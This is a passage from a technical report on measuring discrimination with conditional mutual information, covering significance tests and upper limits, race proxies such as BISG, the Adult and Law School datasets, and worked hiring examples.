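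Shah and Peters propose a test of this kind, the generalised covariance measure. The auditor predicts each applicant's admission from the covariates, and separately predicts whether the applicant is a woman. Each prediction leaves a residual, the difference between what is true of the applicant (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. The auditor multiplies the two residuals for each applicant to get Rᵢ, then computes

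T = √n · mean(R) / SD(R)

If admission and sex are independent given X, and the predictions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution. The auditor rejects independence at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

"Good enough" mainly means that the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so one accurate regression can make up for a poor one. The requirement is fairly mild, but the auditor can't directly observe how far a regression is from the truth.

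Suppose both predictions are 5 percentage points too high for the same half of the applicants and 5 points too low for the rest, perhaps because both regressions miss the same nonlinear effect of test scores. With equal groups and a 50% admission rate, this shifts T by 1 in a sample of 10,000, and the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis 17% of the time. In a sample of 100,000, that rises to 88%. A larger sample makes this error more likely unless the regressions also become more accurate.

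*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) argues that tests fail on real problems because of such regression errors, rather than because of attributes hidden in distant decimal places. The paper studies a more flexible, kernel-based test that nearly includes the residual-covariance test as a special case. In one simulation, this test falsely rejected conditional independence 21% of the time when the same covariates drove both the predictions and the dependence the test looked for, and 10% of the time when the covariates were different. The paper also proves that a valid test with real power exists when the true regressions are known. Training the regressions on separate data does not solve the problem by itself.

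The residual-covariance test also misses some kinds of unequal treatment. For a yes-or-no decision, the covariance within a stratum is p(1−p)d, where p is the share of women and d is the women's admission rate minus the men's. Unlike conditional mutual information, this covariance can be negative, so opposite gaps can cancel across strata. At the university where chemistry favoured men by 40 points and English favoured women by 40 points, the covariances are −0.1 and 0.1. Their average is zero, so the test would not detect the dependence at any sample size, although I(Y;A|X) is 0.086 nats.

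A weighted version can fix this by multiplying each product of residuals by a number that depends on X. With a weight of −1 for chemistry and 1 for English, the average becomes 0.1. One way to find the weights is to predict the sign of the product from X in separate data. He and colleagues warn that tuning their own test to be more sensitive can also make false rejections more common, because the tuning may pick up regression errors instead of real dependence. They see essentially the same trade-off in choosing weights.

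### From "not significant" to an upper limit

Failing to reject independence does not show that the value is small. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university that admits about half of them, and we condition on no other variables. To be significant at the 5% level, the estimate has to exceed 0.0096 nats, which corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points in admission rates. If the true gap is 10 points, the test will miss it 71% of the time.

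Ferrara suggests calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size. Disparities below this minimum fall in a "no-power zone", where the data are insufficient to reject fairness. Publishing the minimum next to a non-significant result would show readers how large a disparity the test could have missed.

To show that a value is small, an auditor has to reverse the test. Before seeing the results, the auditor chooses the largest tolerable value, b, and then tests whether the data rule out values of b or more. The easiest way to report this is with a one-sided 95% upper limit, the largest true value that the data do not reject at the 5% level. If the limit is below b, the auditor can say that the value is tolerably small.

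With strata, the auditor can use the noise level from the permutations to find an upper limit on the true value, which is the largest value that would not usually produce an estimate higher than the one observed. Suppose 10,000 applicants fall into 500 balanced strata and the estimate exactly equals the average noise. The corrected estimate is zero, but the upper limit is about 0.003 nats. By the bound √(2·I(Y;A|X)), the typical gap could still be almost 8 points, so this audit couldn't rule out a 5-point gap. Fewer strata would give a tighter limit, but the measure would then control for less about the applicants.

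With a classifier, the auditor can use the targeted estimate. The influence function vanishes only when the true value is zero, so a normal approximation is justified when the true value is b, if the sample is large and the classifier accurate. The standard error should be calculated at b, because an estimate near zero has a standard error near zero, which makes the limit look too precise. For small b, this standard error is about √(2b/n), where n is the size of the evaluation sample.

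If b is 0.00125 nats and n is 10,000, the standard error is 0.0005. To rule out b, the estimate must be below 0.00125 − 1.645 × 0.0005, or about 0.0004 nats. The targeted estimator's average error in the simulation with 5,000 people was 0.0006, which is larger than that cutoff. An auditor should therefore simulate data like their own, with the true conditional mutual information set to b, and check how often the upper confidence limit falls below b.

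Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, calculate how many people are enough to distinguish a value of zero from one of at least b when all variables are discrete. For two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and any realistic number of strata K, this number grows like K^(7/8)/b, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since b is proportional to the square of the gap between the groups, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. Their test may give either answer for values between zero and b, so a result of "independent" supports only the claim that the value is below b.

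For a continuous X, even an upper limit depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Suppose a university admits every man and no woman when the thirtieth decimal place of the applicant's test score is even, and every woman and no man when it is odd. With equal numbers of men and women, I(Y;A|X) is 0.693 nats, the maximum, but at any measurable precision, admission looks random for both sexes. If the auditor doesn't know which rule to look for, no sample can distinguish this university from a fair one. Setting a limit below 0.693 nats therefore requires assuming that admission chances change smoothly with the covariates, or at least that the classifier can learn how they change.

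## When the protected attribute has to be guessed

Estimating I(Y;A|X) requires a record of each person's protected attribute, which many lenders and insurers don't have. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, but its rules generally forbid them to ask about race except on mortgage applications. Auditors therefore guess race from names and addresses, and errors in the guesses usually make the measured value too small.

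### From a name and an address to a probability

The most common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, explained how it used the method in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The main steps are:

1. Look up the surname in a census list, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups.
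2. Locate the applicant's address on a census map, and find the share of each group's national population that lives in that area.
3. Multiply the two shares for each group, then divide by the sum of the products for all six groups.

With r for the group, s for the surname and g for the area, this is

P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) · P(g|r) / Σ P(r′|s) · P(g|r′)

The CFPB's example is a person named Smith in California, although real audits use much smaller areas. Of Americans named Smith, 22.22% are Black, and 6.03% of Black adults live in California. Multiplying these gives 0.0134. The products for all six groups add up to 0.0806, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.0134/0.0806, or 16.6%. This is lower than 22.22% because California has 12% of all American adults but only 6% of Black adults.

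A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by the share of each group that has the applicant's first name. Both methods assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails if, for example, relatives with the same surname live near each other.

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race. The correlation between the BISG probability and reported race was 0.81 for Hispanic applicants, 0.70 for Black applicants and only 0.06 for American Indians. Some auditors count people as members of a group if their probability is at least 80%. This rule would have missed 61% of applicants who reported that they were Black.

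Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) recount in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that regulators relied on guessed race in a series of car-loan cases. In the first, in 2013, Ally Bank had to pay $80 million. Critics questioned whether guesses could support such penalties.

### Why errors usually lower the value

Let  be the guessed attribute. The chain rule gives two ways to split the information that A and  together provide about the outcome, and setting them equal gives

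I(Y;Â|X) = I(Y;A|X) − I(Y;A|Â,X) + I(Y;Â|A,X)

If errors in the guess are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same A and X, the last term is zero. The middle term can't be negative, so the measured value can't exceed the true one:

I(Y;Â|X) ≤ I(Y;A|X)

This is the data-processing inequality, which fairness researchers usually apply to the model. Gupta and colleagues write that nothing a model does to a representation of a person can add information about the protected attribute. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) includes the condition that the model must see only the representation. The corresponding condition here is that the guess relates to the outcome only through A and X.

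Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and the groups are the same size. The mutual information between approval and group is 0.0201 nats. An auditor guesses each applicant's group and is right for 85% of each group, with random errors. Among people the auditor places in group 1, the approval rate is 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40%, or 57%. For group 2 it is 43%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the mutual information falls by about half, to 0.0098 nats, however large the sample is.

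For small gaps, random errors in guessing the group multiply the value by roughly the square of the correlation between guessed and true group. That correlation is 0.7 in this example. The value shrinks more when one group is small. If group 2 were 10% of applicants and the auditor were still right for 85% of each group, 61% of the people the auditor placed in group 2 would belong to group 1, and the value would fall by about three quarters. With a correlation of 0.06, as for American Indians, almost none of it would remain.

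Guessed labels also make proxies harder to detect, because they move a group's share at any value of a feature closer to its share of the whole population. Sharma therefore recommends lower thresholds for the proxy test when race is guessed.

### When the address is also held fixed

If X contains the address from which the auditor guessed race, X partly determines the guess Â. H(Â|X) is then small, and the measured conditional mutual information cannot exceed it.

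Suppose half the applicants live in the north, where 80% belong to group 1, and half live in the south, where 80% belong to group 2. A quarter of each group have surnames found only in that group, and the other surnames reveal nothing. The auditor uses the surname to identify the group if it is revealing and otherwise guesses the area's majority group. Again, 85% of the guesses are correct. The lender still approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 in both areas.

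| Source of group membership | Nothing held fixed, nats | Address held fixed, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.0201 | 0.0129 |
| Guess from surname and address | 0.0098 | 0.0027 |
| Guess from address alone | 0.0072 | 0 |
| Guess from surname alone, otherwise "unknown" | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

With the address held fixed, the guess from surname and address gives about a fifth of the true value, instead of half. In the north, 20% of applicants belong to group 2, but the auditor assigns only 5% to it. A guess from the address alone gives zero whatever the lender does. With the address fixed, the surname alone gives a higher value than the combined guess, even though it leaves three quarters of applicants unclassified. This is because the combined guess puts northerners with unrevealing surnames in the same category as those who certainly belong to group 1.

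The life-insurance tests that Colorado proposed in 2023 avoid this problem, because they use addresses to guess race but do not hold them fixed.

### When errors are related to the outcome

Suppose a different lender ignores group membership but approves 70% of northerners and 30% of southerners. The true approval rates are 62% for group 1 and 38% for group 2, so the mutual information is 0.029 nats with nothing held fixed. When the auditor guesses group from surname and address, the rates become 68% and 32%, and the value rises to 0.066 nats. The guesses exaggerate the gap because the auditor mistakes some northerners in group 2 for members of group 1, and northerners are approved more often. The last term of the identity is now positive and larger than the middle one.

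Errors related to the outcome can also hide dependence completely. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) give an example with one feature between 0 and 1. In group 1, 80% of people have values below 0.5 and 20% have values above 0.75. In group 2, 60% have values between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40% have values above 0.75. Guessing the most likely group from the feature puts people below 0.5 in group 1 and people above it in group 2, which is right for 90% of people.

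A model then adds 0.3 to values below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from the others. Scores in each guessed group are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so the score is independent of the guess. But 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 score below 0.55. The mutual information between score and true group is 0.020 nats, the same as for the lender with a 20-point gap. Everyone whose group is guessed wrong is in group 1, has a high value and scores above 0.55.

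Their other example is a model that adjusts its scores by group and gives both groups the same distribution of scores when it uses the true groups. With guessed groups, 25% of one group and 50% of the other score above 0.625. Generali Lince and colleagues call the general result folklore but could not find a precise earlier reference.

With two groups, if the conditional mutual information is zero for the guessed attribute, it is also zero for the true attribute A, provided that the errors in the guess are unrelated to the outcome given A and X and that the guess is informative about A at every value of X.

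### Reported and guessed race in North Carolina

North Carolina's voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race, so Xin and colleagues could compare guessed race with reported race. They took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences in 100 ZIP codes and assigned each one the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group, gender and ZIP code. They regressed the premium on race, using either reported race or the group BIFSG rated most likely. The BIFSG guess matched reported race for 81% of people, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

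The table shows how much higher each group's monthly premium was than that of white voters, in dollars. ZIP conditions are median family income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Reported, no controls | Guessed, no controls | Reported, age and gender | Guessed, age and gender | Reported, also ZIP conditions | Guessed, also ZIP conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
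| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | 2.55 | 3.26 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Others | 2.53 | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

To isolate the effect of mixing people from different groups, Xin and colleagues also replaced each premium with the average for the person's reported race, then regressed these averages on guessed race. The gaps all shrank, by 18% to 47%. White voters were the majority and had the lowest premiums, so the white voters BIFSG placed in other groups lowered the averages of those groups.

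The paper proves that mixing reduces the variation between groups if errors between each pair of groups balance out. They did not balance well here, since BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. But the result holds without this condition, because the average for each guessed group is a weighted average of the true groups' averages, and such averaging can never increase the overall variation. This is the regression counterpart of the data-processing inequality.

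With the actual premiums, the guessed gap for Black voters was about 30% too large, with or without controls. ZIP code affects both the premium and the guess. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the statewide share, BIFSG's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. (The paper's formula for this error has the opposite sign, but the totals in its table of guesses fit this reading.) For the other groups, the controls brought the guessed and reported gaps within 6 cents of each other.

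The study examines regression coefficients rather than conditional mutual information, so its effect sizes do not carry over. Both mechanisms still apply, because mixing and related errors affect any comparison between groups. In these data, everyone with the same ZIP code, age group and gender has the same premium, so I(Y;A|X) is zero for both reported and guessed race when X includes all three. It would probably also be zero if X instead contained age, gender and the exact values of income, poverty and unemployment for each ZIP code, since few of the 100 ZIP codes are likely to match on all of those values. The regression still finds a gap because it assumes that premiums change linearly with each of these figures.

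### Estimating gaps from probabilities

Auditors can use the race probabilities directly instead of assigning each person a single race label. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, compare two ways to do this, weighting and regression. Weighting counts someone with an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 as 0.8 of a member of group 1 and 0.2 of a member of group 2. In a large sample, this gives the right gap if the outcome is independent of race given the facts used to guess race. Regressing the outcome on the probabilities gives the right gap if the outcome is independent of those facts given race.

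For the two lenders above, with probabilities of 80% and 20% based on address alone, the results are:

| Lender | True gap, points | Weighting, points | Regression, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves by group | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Approves by area | 24 | 24 | 67 |

An auditor who sees only each area's approval rate can't tell which method to trust. Fisher and colleagues consider the condition for weighting unrealistic in most lending, because race and approval are linked in ways that names and addresses don't capture. They suggest regression with probabilities based on surnames alone, because addresses are more likely to influence approval directly. This makes the estimates noisier. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, their approach reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. Part of the improvement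 may come from using race probabilities that took income into account, which the weighting method did not do.

BIRDiE, a method by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, also relies on surnames but allows location to affect the outcome. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded covariates. This suits an audit that holds the address fixed. The assumption would fail if, for example, a lender treated Indian and Vietnamese applicants differently and the records grouped both as Asian. In a test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reduced errors in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

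### A subsample with recorded race

A company can also ask some of its customers about their race, or match them to voter records. If this subsample is representative, the auditor can compute the measure from it without guessing anyone's race, but the subsample may be too small. With 1,000 people in 50 strata, chance alone adds about 0.025 nats to the estimate.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use the subsample to check whether weighting and regression give lower and upper limits on the gap. Let b be the probability that a person belongs to the group in question, with A equal to 1 for members and 0 for others. If b is accurate, then in a large sample

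weighting estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y,A|b)] / Var(A)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y,b|A)] / Var(b)

If the average covariances are both positive or both negative, the true gap lies between the two estimates, and the sign determines which estimate is the upper limit. If the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction and do not bracket the gap. The subsample is needed only to determine the signs, and the estimates come from the rest of the data. On voter and COMPAS data, the resulting ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from an earlier method that did not use recorded race.

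These limits apply to gaps, but an auditor can calculate them within each stratum and convert them to nats. With equal groups and a 50% approval rate, a gap of 7 to 20 percentage points becomes 0.0025 to 0.020 nats. If X contains the address, only surnames make b vary within a stratum, so Var(b) is small and the regression estimate may be too noisy to give a useful limit.

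## Two datasets with values near zero

Rudoler and colleagues tried their estimator on two datasets that record the protected attribute. The Adult dataset contains the sex and income of Americans who answered a 1994 survey. The Law School dataset contains the race of law students and whether they passed the bar exam. In both, the conditional mutual information is close to zero, but the parity gap is nearly 20 points.

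| | Adult: income above $50,000, by sex | Law School: passed the bar, by race |
|---|---|---|
| I(Y;A\|X), first version (February 2025) | −0.00 (−0.00 to −0.00) | −0.00 (−0.00 to −0.00) |
| I(Y;A\|X), revision (2026) | 0.0008 (0.0003 to 0.0014) | 0.0001 (−0.0002 to 0.0005) |
| Parity gap, revision | about 18 points | about 19 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

These parity gaps come from each person's estimated chance of the outcome given X alone. If men and women with the same X were equally likely to have a high income, the gap would equal the raw difference between their high-income rates. In the Adult data, that difference is about 19 points. Nearly all of it therefore comes from men and women having different covariates, and perhaps a point or two from different rates among people with the same covariates.

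### From "independent" to 0.0008

For Adult, X consists of age, weekly hours, education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains and losses, race, native country, marital status and relationship. In the first version of the paper, Asemota and Hooker concluded that income and sex are conditionally independent.

Their figures were rounded too coarsely to support that conclusion. A value of −0.00 could be anything between −0.005 and zero, and 0.005 nats corresponds to a 10-point gap in outcome rates when the groups are equal in size and half of all people have the outcome. Conditional mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign can only come from estimation error. In the same paper, Asemota and Hooker called their estimator unsuitable for inference about this measure.

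The revision's interval excludes zero, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. The evidence for dependence is still modest, because such intervals are unreliable near zero and the estimator's average error was 0.0006 nats in the simulation with 5,000 people. The error may well be smaller for the Adult estimate, which uses far more data (29,718 people for training and 19,813 for evaluation).

### Husbands and wives

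The relationship variable describes a person's place in the family. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the Adult file, lists six values: Wife, Own-child, Husband, Not-in-family, Other-relative and Unmarried.

Asemota and Hooker scored each covariate's importance by adding the covariates one at a time in random orders and averaging how much each one changed the result. Relationship scored highest for the conditional measure. Relationship and marital status scored highest for the parity gap, and Asemota and Hooker thought this was probably because some values, such as "Husband", determine sex. A high score for the conditional measure does not show whether a covariate helps explain income or reveals sex, since either can raise the score.

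They also wrote that married people's higher incomes were largely joint incomes, but the outcome in the data is individual income. Ding, Hardt and colleagues established this in *Retiring Adult* (2021) by tracing the file back to the census survey behind it.

Neither version of the paper counts how many people the relationship variable leaves without a counterpart of the other sex, but Sharma gives enough figures to work this out for the standard Adult file. The exceptions in the first two rows are inferred from Sharma's confidence bounds, and the third row is found by subtraction.

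| Relationship | People | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,716 | 19,715 | 1 |
| Wife | 2,331 | 3 | 2,328 |
| The four other values | 26,795 | about 12,900 | about 13,900 |
| All | 48,842 | about 32,600 | about 16,200 |

For 45% of people, then, the relationship variable almost completely determines sex. The revision used Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of the file, which has 49,531 people, but the two files are similar enough for these counts to serve as a guide.

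Suppose every man in the file earned more than $50,000 and no woman did. With relationship held fixed, husbands and wives would add only 0.0007 nats to the value, all of it because of the four exceptions. If X included marital status but not relationship, the same incomes would add about 0.16 nats among married people, over 200 times as much. Marital status puts husbands and wives in one category, which is 89% men, while relationship separates the men from the women almost completely.

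The measure can therefore miss a kind of discrimination it might be expected to catch. Suppose employers paid a premium to husbands and nobody else. Only one woman in the file would be eligible, so in practice the premium would go to men. But the value would hardly change, because the measure compares husbands with other husbands.

The classifier behind the revised estimate could easily have learned the pattern. Rudoler and colleagues numbered the categories in alphabetical order, which puts Husband first and Wife last, so a decision tree can separate either from the rest with a single split.

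### The gap among everyone else

The other 55% of people are in categories that contain both sexes, and overall they are 48% men and 52% women. If the whole value of 0.0008 nats comes from them, their average is 0.0008/0.55, or about 0.0015 nats.

Converting this to percentage points requires the share of these people who earn more than $50,000. The sources don't give income rates by relationship, but they imply an upper limit for women. About 1,780 women in the file (11%) earn more than $50,000, so even if none of them were wives, they would be only 13% of the 13,900 women in the four shared categories. The table shows the gap between men's and women's rates in percentage points, assuming that the gap is the same for everyone in these categories and that men's rates are higher.

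| Overall value, nats | 13% of these women have high incomes | 5% of these women have high incomes | Largest gap at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 (lower end of the interval) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.0008 (estimate) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.0014 (upper end) | 5.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

A gap of 2.6 points can be a large relative difference. If 5% of the women have high incomes, then 7.6% of the men do, so men are about 1.5 times as likely as women to have a high income.

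The true gap could be larger, because other covariates also differ between men and women. Sharma finds that 94% of the 242 private household workers are women, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) notes that working hours depend on sex. If every stratum within the shared categories were split 80 to 20 by sex instead of roughly evenly, 0.0008 nats would correspond to a gap of about 5 points at the 13% rate. The gap might also be much wider in a few occupations and absent elsewhere.

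The relationship variable does not fully explain the near-zero value. Knowing someone's relationship still leaves up to 0.38 nats of uncertainty about their sex, on average, so the value could have been hundreds of times larger. At the 13% rate, a uniform 10-point gap between men and women in the shared categories would have produced about 0.005 nats, six times the estimate. The result is some evidence that, outside the Husband and Wife categories, men and women with similar records had fairly similar chances of earning more than $50,000. It provides almost no evidence about the 60% of men listed as husbands, or about how their incomes compare with those of wives.

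### What the income survey leaves out

Even a precise zero for the whole dataset would not rule out discrimination by any employer. Rudoler and colleagues define X as the features available to a decision-maker, but these incomes depend on what thousands of employers paid, how many hours people worked and which jobs they took. The data could include an employer that underpaid women alongside others that did not, and X does not identify the employer.

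The measure also misses pay differences below the $50,000 threshold. A man who earned $45,000 and a woman with the same covariates who earned $30,000 have the same outcome in this file. Most women earned less than $50,000. According to Ding and colleagues, that was the 89th percentile among women and the 76th overall in 1994, when the median income was $26,000.

Ding and colleagues recovered the exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. For a standard model, both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap varied substantially with the threshold. They did not compute conditional mutual information, but it also depends on the threshold, so a value of 0.0008 at $50,000 does not show the value at $25,000.

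More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used Adult by 2021, mostly to develop and compare methods. Ding and colleagues offer their replacement datasets for the same purpose and say they are not studying inequality itself. The Adult result is likewise best read as a demonstration of an estimator.

### Bar passage and race

The Law School dataset has 20,798 students, and the protected attribute is whether a student is White or non-White. The covariates are law-school admission test (LSAT) score, undergraduate grades, first-year and cumulative law-school grades, two class-rank deciles, law-school tier, family income, sex, and whether the student attended full-time.

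No ordinary score, grade or income bracket determines a student's race the way "Husband" determines sex, though together these covariates may still predict race to some extent. The 19-point parity gap depends only on X, so it shows that the covariates differ between the groups in ways that matter for passing.

About 89% of the students passed. If 15% were non-White, a 19-point gap would mean roughly 8% of White students and 27% of non-White students failed. The gap is far smaller among students with the same covariates. For any non-White share between 10% and 20%, a value of 0.0001 nats corresponds to a typical gap of 1 to 1.5 points, and the upper end of the interval, 0.0005, corresponds to about 2.5 to 3.3 points. These conversions assume that the non-White share is the same at every value of X. The upper end is also not a firm limit, because it is smaller than the estimator's average error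 in the simulation with 5,000 people.

Taken at face value, the result supports the claim that race adds little to the prediction of who passes once one knows a student's academic record, law school and family income. If examiners had marked non-White candidates down heavily, those candidates would have failed more often than White candidates with similar records, and the value would have been higher. Unlike in Adult, the outcome here comes from an identifiable process, and a small value is some evidence about that process.

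The value is not evidence about the stages before the exam, because conditioning on X holds their results fixed. Suppose some law schools taught non-White students less well, which lowered those students' grades and bar results. Comparing students with equal grades would remove much of the resulting gap in bar results. Holding the school's tier fixed likewise takes admissions decisions as given, and holding family income fixed takes as given any advantage that money buys, such as time off work to study. An auditor would have to defend each of these choices and ask how the groups came to differ in each covariate.

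The LSAT, which had the largest effect on the results of any covariate in the first version of the paper, is the hardest case. If it understated how well non-White students would do on the bar exam, they would pass more often than White students with the same score, which would tend to raise the conditional mutual information. A near-zero value is therefore mild evidence that the LSAT and the other covariates predict bar passage about equally well for both groups. But the value would not reflect a flaw shared by both exams. For example, both might understate non-White candidates' ability as lawyers by rewarding a skill that lawyers rarely need.

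The Adult result would be easier to interpret if the comparison included more people with a counterpart of the other sex. For the Law School data, even perfect matching of students would not show whether the 19-point gap was fair.

Decisions based on the academic record can still do harm when the value is near zero. Among students who passed the bar, Asemota and Hooker estimated that the chance of passing predicted from X was 12 percentage points higher on average for White students than for non-White students (with an interval of 6 to 18). A law firm that used such predictions to make offers before the exam would reject a larger share of the non-White students who went on to pass than of the White students who did.

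## Checks that separate equal treatment from an absorbed attribute

The Adult value of 0.0008 nats was hard to interpret without knowing that the relationship column almost determines sex for 45% of the people in the file. An auditor should therefore publish other figures alongside I(Y;A|X). A comparison of two hypothetical employers shows what each figure adds.

### Two hiring rules

A hotel has equal numbers of applicants from group 0 and group 1. Half of each group pass a skills test (S = 1) and half fail (S = 0). Applicants live in one of two neighbourhoods, R = 0 or R = 1, and the neighbourhood's number matches the applicant's group for 95% of people, whatever their skill. The hotel hires each applicant with probability

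0.3 + 0.3S + 0.2A

so belonging to group 1 adds 20 percentage points at either skill level.

For a yes-or-no decision, the value in a stratum is the entropy of the decision at the overall hiring rate, minus the average entropy at the two groups' own rates. Let h(q) = −q log q − (1−q) log(1−q). With only skill held fixed, the values are

failed the test: h(0.4) − ½h(0.3) − ½h(0.5) = 0.0210 nats

passed the test: h(0.7) − ½h(0.6) − ½h(0.8) = 0.0242 nats

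and their average is I(Y;A|S) = 0.0226 nats.

Holding neighbourhood fixed as well gives four strata of equal size, and in each of them 95% of the applicants belong to one group.

| Stratum | Share in group 1 | Group 0 hired | Group 1 hired | All hired | Value, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, R = 0 | 5% | 30% | 50% | 31% | 0.0041 |
| S = 0, R = 1 | 95% | 30% | 50% | 49% | 0.0039 |
| S = 1, R = 0 | 5% | 60% | 80% | 61% | 0.0044 |
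| S = 1, R = 1 | 95% | 60% | 80% | 79% | 0.0049 |

The average is now 0.0043 nats, about a fifth of the previous value, although the hotel has not changed its rule.

A courier company has the same applicants but hires with probability 0.3 + 0.3S + 0.2R. It never considers an applicant's group.

| Held fixed | Hotel, nats | Courier company, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0203 | 0.0165 |
| Skill | 0.0226 | 0.0182 |
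| Neighbourhood | 0.0039 | 0 |
| Skill and neighbourhood | 0.0043 | 0 |

With skill and neighbourhood held fixed, the courier company's value is exactly zero. As with the shipyard and the warehouse, only a judgement about the covariate can determine whether zero is the right answer. Zero may be right if neighbourhood 1 is next to the depot and couriers have to start at five in the morning. If the company prefers neighbourhood 1 because few members of group 0 live there, the right answer is 0.0182.

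### Figures to read with the value

The first checks are the parity gap and I(Y;A). The parity gap is 20 points at the hotel and 18 at the courier company, so both have a disparity that the covariates could absorb. If the parity gap and I(Y;A) were near zero, a small I(Y;A|X) would usually mean that the decision and the group were unrelated from the start. The exception is when two effects cancel, as in the job advert that only skilled men and unskilled women saw.

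The auditor should then check how well X predicts A. With skill and neighbourhood in X, H(A|X) is 0.199 nats at both employers, compared with 0.693 for H(A). If H(A|X) were close to H(A), that would rule out the covariates having absorbed the attribute. Because H(A|X) is an average, the auditor should also count the people who belong to the smaller group in their stratum, who make up 5% of applicants here.

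Next, the auditor can turn the upper confidence limit on I(Y;A|X), written U, into a conditional gap:

typical gap ≤ √( U / (2 · average of p(1−p)) )

Here p is the share of group 1 in a stratum, and the average is taken over all applicants. The typical gap is a root-mean-square weighted toward strata where the groups are balanced. At the hotel, p(1−p) is 0.0475 in every stratum, so substituting I(Y;A|X) = 0.0043 nats gives 21 points, close to the true 20. The simpler √(2·I(Y;A|X)) assumes balanced strata and would give 9 points. In a sample of 10,000 applicants, U would be about 0.006 nats and the limit about 25 points.

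The auditor can also estimate the signed gap directly. Of 10,000 applicants, about 500 live in the neighbourhood where the other group predominates. That is enough to estimate the average gap to within about 4 points, and so to distinguish the hotel's 20-point gap from the courier company's gap of zero. With 1,000 applicants, the margin would be about 13 points.

Huang and Hooker propose testing the gap against a tolerance with equivalence tests, which drug regulators adopted to check that two products work alike. The result is a pass, a fail or "insufficient information". With a tolerance of 5 points, an estimated gap of zero at the courier company would pass with 10,000 applicants but give "insufficient information" with 1,000.

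After that, the auditor can recalculate the value using only strata that contain enough of both groups, for example those where the smaller group makes up at least 10%. This prevents strata with almost no one to compare from diluting the value. In the Adult data, leaving out husbands and wives roughly doubles the value. At the hotel, no stratum meets the 10% requirement, and the auditor should report that instead of a number. The auditor should also report the signed gap for each large stratum, to show whether a small average hides a large gap.

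The last figure is the conditional mutual information given only the justified covariates. If only skill is justified, that is 0.0226 nats at the hotel and 0.0182 at the courier company. If the value stays small without the doubtful covariates, the auditor can rule out discrimination through them. For a partly justified covariate, the auditor can instead condition on an estimate of risk, as in risk-adjusted regression.

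Ferrara adds a check on how a model reaches its outputs. It calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each person's score, and trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from those contributions alone. This can reveal a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the overall rates match. Ferrara writes that a prediction better than chance proves the model is treating groups differently. But the check would also flag the shipyard, because passing the welding test raises an applicant's score and reveals their group 90% of the time. A positive result shows that the model relies on something that differs between groups, and someone still has to decide whether the model should be allowed to use it.

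### Removing and re-adding covariates

If the value is small, the auditor will want to know which covariate made it small. With skill held fixed throughout, the chain rule gives

I(Y;A|S) − I(Y;A|S,R) = I(Y;R|S) − I(Y;R|S,A)

The left side is how much the value falls when the auditor adds neighbourhood to the covariates. It is 0.018 nats at both employers, so the auditor cannot tell from its size whether an employer used neighbourhood or had applicants whose neighbourhood predicted their group.

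The last term, I(Y;R|S,A), does show this. It is the information that neighbourhood gives about hiring among people of the same skill and group. At the hotel it is zero, so neighbourhood played no part in hiring and predicted it only as a proxy for group. At the courier company it is 0.0043 nats, because applicants from neighbourhood 1 have a 20-point advantage within each group. The term is small because group now almost determines neighbourhood, and the hotel's value is small for the same reason. It also needs converting into a gap.

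The credit a covariate gets depends on when the auditor adds it. At the hotel:

| Order | Change from skill, nats | Change from neighbourhood, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, then neighbourhood | +0.0022 | −0.0182 |
| Neighbourhood, then skill | +0.0004 | −0.0165 |

The order in which covariates are added makes a modest difference here, but it can completely change the effect attributed to each one. In the job advert example, adding skill first raised the value to its maximum, and adding school type then brought it back to zero. If school type is added first, neither covariate changes the value.

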